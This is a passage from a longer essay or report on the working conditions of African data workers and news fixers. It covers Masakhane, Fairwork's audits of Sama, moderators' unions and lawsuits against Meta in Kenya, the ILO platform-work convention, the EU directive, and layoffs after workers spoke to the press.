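Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of researchers who develop language technology for African languages. Members collect the data, train the models and judge the results themselves. In a 2020 study, they reported machine translation results for more than 30 languages, with human evaluation for about a third. Some contributors had no formal training in the field. This is probably the closest data work has come to the partnership behind the Panama Papers, because people who would elsewhere only supply sentences can help decide what to build.

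Masakhane also shares the Panama Papers' limits. A volunteer may gain skills, authorship and a route to a research job, but someone who needs to pay rent this month may prefer Karya's $5 an hour. Its members also have scarce knowledge to offer, because little data exists for their languages.

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers study their own working conditions. The sociologist Milagros Miceli leads the project, which published its first results in July 2024. About 15 workers from several countries chose their own questions and presented their findings in essays, films, podcasts and other forms. Michael Geoffrey Asia, the Kenyan annotator who had labelled pornographic footage, later contributed an account of the emotional labour behind AI companions.

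The workers gained a public voice and gave readers evidence that a company would be unlikely to publish. Worker-researchers can also obtain documents, as the former moderators did when they used European data law to get their contracts, because they knew which ones to ask for. Neither project gave workers any control over the companies they studied. Research is also temporary work, and a worker who publishes under her own name may find it harder to get another labelling contract. Such projects should pay workers for their time, let them use pseudonyms and help them if an employer retaliates.

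### What a worker-owned firm would need

Worker-owned annotation firms would go further, because the people doing the labelling would elect the managers and decide what to do with any profit. No such firm seems to have published enough about its pay and revenue to show whether its members do better. But such a firm could pay workers more. Under OpenAI's contracts with Sama, workers took home at most $2 of the $12.50 hourly price. A cooperative that charged the same price and spent half of it on tax and other costs could pay $6.25 an hour.

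Finding the money to start could be harder than running the office. If 100 members each worked 160 hours a month at $5 an hour, wages would come to $80,000 a month. If a client took two months to pay its bills, the cooperative would need $160,000 before any money came in. Fixers who pay for hotels in advance have the same problem on a smaller scale. Large clients may also require security checks that a new firm can't afford, and they would be free to choose a cheaper supplier.

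A developer could remove some of these obstacles by paying for the first two months in advance and guaranteeing a minimum amount of work for a year. That would cost it little compared with the billions AI companies spend on data. It would also test worker ownership more fairly than asking a new cooperative to win an auction against an established outsourcing firm.

### The missing next step for labellers

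Many fixers could become partners with little change to their work because they already do much of a reporter's job. Ashraf's co-producer title, for example, described work he had already done. A data worker who draws boxes around pedestrians does little of an engineer's job, and a new title wouldn't change the work they do.

Labellers can move up to checking other people's work, training recruits or writing instructions, but there are few such jobs. If one team leader supervises 20 people, an office with 1,000 labellers needs only 50 leaders, so filling every post from within would still leave 95% of them labelling. A client should open these jobs to labellers, but it can't offer promotion instead of decent pay.

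Becoming a partner is a smaller step for workers whose knowledge shapes the result. A speaker of a language with little data can explain why a translation is wrong, and a moderator from Ethiopia may see that a rule misses a local threat. A client could pay such workers to help write the guidelines and give them a say in the final version. For other workers, higher wages and a share of the revenue are more promising than a new role, because they can benefit without first becoming managers or researchers.

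## Enforcing the terms

A promise of better pay or a share of the revenue does little for a worker who can't make the client keep it. Fixers and data workers have tried to hold clients to their promises through voluntary codes, collective action, lawsuits and new laws. A code is the easiest of these for a worker to use, since she can cite it without a lawyer or the support of colleagues, but a client loses little by ignoring it. A court can order a client to pay, but the first big lawsuit over data work in Kenya was still waiting for a hearing date almost four years after it began.

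### Codes for newsrooms

The Global Reporting Centre's two-page list of recommendations is the closest thing fixers have to a code that covers all their terms. It recommends that newsrooms pay local journalists promptly, give them written contracts and insurance as close as possible to that of their foreign colleagues, include them in award submissions, and provide a way for them to take complaints to senior editors.

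A media organisation that agrees to the list is also responsible for making sure that its subcontractors, such as freelancers and production companies, agree to it. This could help someone like TF, the "fixer of a fixer" from Herat whose foreign clients never dealt with him, because a broadcaster that had adopted the list could no longer treat his pay as solely the Kabul fixer's responsibility.

However, the clause only requires the broadcaster to get its subcontractors to agree to the list, and nobody has to check whether they follow it. It also protects only "local journalists", and TF had a day job in construction, so a client could argue that he wasn't one. More importantly, the list doesn't name any newsroom that has signed up, and a fixer has nobody else to turn to if the senior editors reject a complaint.

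News organisations including AFP, the Associated Press and Reuters have signed the ACOS Alliance's safety principles, which date from 2015, after Islamic State murdered the American freelancers James Foley and Steven Sotloff. Signatories agree not to give a freelancer a dangerous assignment unless they will take the same responsibility for her as for a staff member if she is injured or kidnapped. Under the principles, they should also show the same concern for local journalists.

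The alliance offers newsrooms a way to assess their own safety practices, but apparently no outsider inspects them. The principles meet one requirement of a working reform, since named clients have adopted them, but have not been shown to meet the other two. Mariam Abu Dagga and Hussam al-Masri, who both died in Gaza, had worked for signatories. An outside check could establish whether their families received what a staff member's family would have.

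Such a check needn't be expensive. Each signatory could give an independent body its payment records for local staff, and the body could phone 20 of those staff a year to ask about pay, insurance and safety. It would also have to ask about the fixers' helpers.

### How Fairwork scores an outsourcing firm

Outsiders have examined at least one AI outsourcing firm much more closely than anyone seems to have examined a newsroom. Fairwork scores firms out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. A firm must earn the first point in a category before it can earn the second. For pay, the first requires the minimum wage and the second a living wage.

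Fairwork's researchers read public documents, question managers and interview workers in confidence for about an hour each, paying them for their time. Outside reviewers then score an anonymised summary of the evidence. The firm sees the provisional result and can submit more evidence or change its policies before the score becomes final. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked proof that the firm met the standard, so the firm may still have met it.

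Sama initially earned no points in 2023. It then supplied more evidence and promised 24 changes, which raised its score to five. In the follow-up report, published in December 2025, it earned three points, one each for the minimum wage, safe conditions and decent contracts. It lost the living-wage point because its calculation left dependants out of the cost of food. It also lost the point for paid leave and a safety net because workers on casual contracts did not have the same protection as others.

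Sama made or promised 22 further changes during the second assessment. It raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings, an increase of 2.3%, or about $5. It also removed contract wording that allowed extra hours without extra pay, which former moderators had found when they obtained their files. These changes come closer to a working reform than either of the fixers' codes, because a named firm raised pay and outsiders recorded it. But $5 a month is very little, and Sama is a supplier whose clients didn't have to do anything.

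Fairwork also awards some points based more on policy than practice. Workers told Fairwork that they weren't always paid for compulsory meetings, corrections and wellness sessions. Sama responded by rewriting its overtime policy to count these as working time, and Fairwork accepted this as enough for the minimum-wage point. Payslips from a few months later would have been better evidence.

Conditions can also change soon after an assessment. Fairwork finalized the score in October 2025. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that documents former workers filed in court show that a shift grew from seven hours to eight hours and 26 minutes by mid-January, while the break fell from 46 minutes to 30. These workers are suing Sama, and their documents may describe only one project, but a client relying on the October score wouldn't have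 known about the change.

Workers can't start a Fairwork assessment themselves; Sama invited Fairwork in 2023. Fairwork now also offers certification to companies at the top of supply chains, which must write its standards into their supplier agreements and accept a follow-up audit. This could achieve more than scoring suppliers, because the client decides how much money there is for wages. It would also do for data workers what the subcontractor clause is meant to do for fixers, but compliance would be checked.

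### Organising workers

Fixers have no shared employer to bargain with. Frontline Freelance Mexico can publish a minimum rate and warn members about bad terms, but its members are self-employed and compete for the same clients. In many countries, competition law also restricts price agreements between self-employed people. No fixers' association appears to have signed a collective agreement with a foreign news organisation, whereas NPR's staff had a union to negotiate their credits.

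Moderators who work in an office are better placed. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in Nairobi with help from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Members of the African Content Moderators Union have since helped researchers trace which outsourcing firms work for which clients. The Data Labelers Association represents platform workers as well. It has surveyed their pay and campaigned against a bill that would protect foreign clients from lawsuits.

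These are useful achievements, but neither organisation seems to have won a pay agreement. Fairwork found that Sama had taken no steps towards collective bargaining. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has since confirmed that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. Somebody would still have to negotiate such an agreement for Sama's annotators.

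Workers who organise can lose their jobs. Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi said that Sama got rid of them for trying to form a union and that the next contractor, Majorel, then refused to hire them, according to MyJoyOnline. In the United States, WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who rated Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some saw the dismissals as retaliation. Google said the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors.

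Google's answer shows why a union that bargains only with a supplier may not get far. A supplier can raise wages out of its own margin, but beyond that it needs the client to pay more. Workers at Covalen, a Meta contractor in Dublin, went on strike in January 2026. A strike at a supplier interrupts the client's work, but it is a much weaker threat if the client can send that work to another country the same week. A union would therefore do better to organise at several of a client's suppliers and demand that the client join the negotiations.

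### Can a foreign client be sued as an employer?

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. His allegations included human trafficking, poor mental health support and union busting. A month later the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him speaking publicly about the case, according to Nothias, a scholar at New York University.

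Meta decided in January 2023 to end Sama's moderation work, and in March the people losing their jobs brought a second case. More than 180 eventually joined it. They alleged that the redundancies were a sham and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. A judge temporarily blocked the redundancies.

Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. The two Meta companies in the case are registered in the United States and Ireland, and their lawyer said they did not trade in Kenya. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, that Meta earns money from them and pays Kenya's digital service tax, and that the alleged violations happened in Nairobi.

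In the Kenya Court of Appeal's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), three judges dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. They left open whether Mutemi was right about Meta's business in Kenya and whether Meta had employed the moderators, holding that these were questions of fact that a court could settle only after hearing the evidence. So Meta has to defend itself in Kenya, but it could still win.

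The ruling that Meta employed the moderators no longer stands, though many accounts of the cases suggest that they have already won that argument. In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya called Meta their true employer and ordered it to make sure they had medical and psychiatric care. The director of Foxglove, a British group that supports the claimants, called this their most important ruling, according to DW's *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*. The appeal judges set aside Ongaya's orders on the same day that they let the cases go ahead. They said he had "impermissibly and dangerously delved" into disputed facts before a trial, as The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports. His ruling is therefore not a sound precedent for suing a client as an employer. Nothias's summary, from March 2026, describes the ruling without mentioning that it was set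 aside.

At trial, Meta can point out that the moderators signed contracts with Sama, which accepts that it was their employer. Meta's lawyer argued that a court shouldn't impose employment terms on companies that never agreed to them. In response, Mutemi cites an earlier Kenyan appeal decision to argue that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work can't escape liability when the work harms someone. She also argues that a company can violate the constitutional rights of people under its control without having a contract with them. If the court accepts this second argument, Meta might owe damages even if it was never the moderators' employer.

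Both arguments depend on how much control Meta had. In April 2026 the court summoned Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta official, to be cross-examined on her written statement, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute her claims that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Documents showing who set targets, who approved new recruits and who could remove a moderator from the project would be better evidence than either side's general description.

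This focus on control could discourage clients from checking on their suppliers. Workers need clients to check payslips and breaks, but a client that does this looks more like an employer, so its lawyers may advise against it. A law could avoid this by making clients responsible for minimum pay and safety whether or not they supervise anyone.

The delays have been hard on the moderators. Mediation failed in October 2023, and that December a judge refused to find Meta in contempt of earlier orders. The court postponed further rulings due in February 2026, according to Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). Kiana Monique Arendse, one of the claimants, said the long case had made it harder to find work and support her family. Many of her colleagues came from other African countries and lost their right to work in Kenya along with their jobs.

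Each moderator wants 30 million shillings (about $230,000) in damages, plus a year's pay for unfair dismissal. The damages for all 185 would total roughly $43 million, enough for other clients to notice. But the April ruling only allowed the case to proceed to a full hearing. In November 2026, the Kenyan group The Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation for data workers, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

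Few data workers could bring a case like this. The moderators had shared an office, and they had Kenyan lawyers and a foreign charity supporting them. Platform workers like Boris, and most fixers, have none of these.

### Three laws and whom they cover

Kenya's Business Laws (Amendment) Bill would make it much harder to bring another case like the moderators'. The Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced it in November 2024, two months after Meta lost its appeals. Clause 10 would make local outsourcing firms solely liable for workers' claims, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. Workers were already suing Sama and Majorel, so the bill would mainly protect Meta, though TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the liability as a new duty for the firms.

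Cheruiyot said the bill would make Kenya more attractive to investors while still respecting its labour laws, Kenyans.co.ke reported. Kenya does compete with other countries for this work. However, a worker who wins a claim can collect only what the defendant is able to pay, and an outsourcing firm that has just lost its largest client may not have much money. Making the firm solely liable would be fairer if it had to carry insurance or the client had to guarantee its debts.

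Thirty-five workers have challenged the bill in court. The Senate asked the judges to reject their petition as speculative because the bill was still before the National Assembly, according to Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law*. Parliament doesn't appear to have passed the bill since.

By contrast, the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention 193, the first binding international standard for platform work, at its annual conference on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026). The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a platform as a company that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request, either online or at a particular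 place. Its definition of a platform worker includes self-employed people and those supplied by an intermediary.

Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that platform workers are paid in full and on time. If an automated system closes a worker's account, she can ask for a written explanation and a review. She can also leave work that she reasonably believes puts her life or health in imminent and serious danger. Where subcontracting is legal, governments must decide which duties belong to the platform and which to the intermediary, so that neither can shift its responsibility to the other.

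The convention is weaker on the amount of pay. It requires the minimum wage only for workers in an employment relationship, and governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. Boris would have a better chance of collecting his 500 francs, but he might still have no right to more. Governments can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they explain why.

No country has to apply the convention yet. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it can't be in force before June 2027, and it will bind only the countries that ratify it. A government could also find it hard to collect a fine from a platform with no office or bank account in its territory.

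The European Union's platform work directive gives stronger protection to fewer people. Parekh and Bell explain in *EU Platform Work Directive* that the directive's central rule is a presumption of employment. If the facts suggest that a platform controls a worker, the law treats her as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This helps the worker because she seldom has the documents to prove her case. The directive also restricts automated monitoring and decisions.

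Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some were slow to do so. According to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive* (2026), Germany was still drafting its legislation in May and was considering whether to require platforms to employ workers directly instead of using subcontractors. Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*. Until a country passes a law to apply the directive, a worker there usually can't enforce it against a private company.

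The directive covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it does not protect someone in Kenya who labels images for a German carmaker. The table compares how the three measures would affect four kinds of data worker.

| | Kenya's bill | ILO convention, once in force | EU directive, once in national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator in Sama's Nairobi office | Could sue Sama but not its client | Unclear, because an ordinary outsourcing office may not count as a platform | Not covered |
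| Platform labeller in Cameroon | No effect | Covered if Cameroon ratifies | Not covered |
| Language specialist on Outlier in Portugal | No effect | Covered if Portugal ratifies | Covered |
| Kenyan student hired over WhatsApp | Unclear, because she may have no identifiable employer | Covered only if Kenya ratifies and an automated system organises the work | Not covered |

Fixers gain almost nothing from these laws, since most of them find clients by word of mouth. Annotators in outsourcing offices might also be left out, because a firm could argue that its human managers assign the work and that it therefore isn't a platform. Many of the best-documented complaints about data work come from these offices, so governments that ratify the convention should say in their national laws whether the offices are included.

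### When the client leaves

A worker who challenges a client through a code, a union or a court can still lose her job if the client takes its business elsewhere. In February 2026, workers at Sama told two Swedish newspapers and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa about footage they were labelling from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Some of it showed people having sex or using the toilet. On 5 March a Sama manager told staff not to comment to the media. On 31 March Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation into the glasses, according to HapaKenya (2026).

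Meta then ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people, about a third of its Kenyan workforce by Fairwork's count. They had six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026).

According to Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026), Sama said that "client programs evolve" and that it had tried and failed to save the work. Thirty of the former workers sued Meta and Sama in August. One of them, identified in court papers as MAE, said that Sama had declared their jobs redundant to frustrate their complaints. The workers want the court to cancel their non-disclosure agreement and award them 100 million shillings (about $770,000) each.

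The timing makes a connection with the press reports plausible, but it doesn't show what the connection was. Meta might have wanted to punish workers who talked, blamed Sama for the leak, or wanted to distance itself from a privacy scandal. Most of the 1,108 people who lost their jobs had presumably never spoken to a reporter. Whatever Meta's reasons were, workers will remember that the next time they decide whether to speak up.

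Something similar happened in Spain, where workers had much stronger legal protection. Telus, a Canadian company that moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people in 2025 and cited the end of its contract. More than half of them had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A small union, FIST, has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, arguing that they were retaliation. The larger unions had already negotiated a redundancy package with Telus, though they couldn't keep Meta as a client.

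A serious objection to enforcement is that if Nairobi becomes known for lawsuits and leaks, AI developers can buy their labels in another city, where workers may get no better terms. This is less of a problem for fixers, because clients can't easily replace their local knowledge.

But clients also leave without any public dispute, as Katya found at Mercor. Workers who accept bad terms to keep a client may lose the client anyway. A researcher could estimate how much complaints add to the risk of losing a client by comparing how long contracts last at suppliers with and without public disputes. Nobody seems to have done this, and three or four well-known cases are too few to answer the question.

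Work that needs local languages is also harder to move abroad. When Meta dropped Sama as its moderation contractor in 2023, it planned to move the work to Majorel, also in Nairobi, according to Foxglove. Moderators who understand Amharic or Somali are easier to find there than in Manila. A rule for every outsourcing firm in Kenya would still have applied after the move, unlike one that covered only Sama. For this kind of work, national laws and citywide unions are therefore more likely to be effective than agreements with one firm. For ordinary image labelling, which is easier to move, the client's own standards have to apply to all its suppliers, wherever they are.

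Clients could also agree in advance on what they will owe workers when they end a contract. Three months' pay for all 1,108 workers, at Sama's lowest Kenyan salary of about $238 a month, would have cost roughly $790,000, about as much as a single claimant in the August lawsuit is asking for. The client should pay the money into a separate account when the contract starts, because a supplier that has just lost its main customer may be unable to pay. The contract should also forbid the client from telling its next supplier whom not to hire, and should allow workers to enforce these terms themselves.
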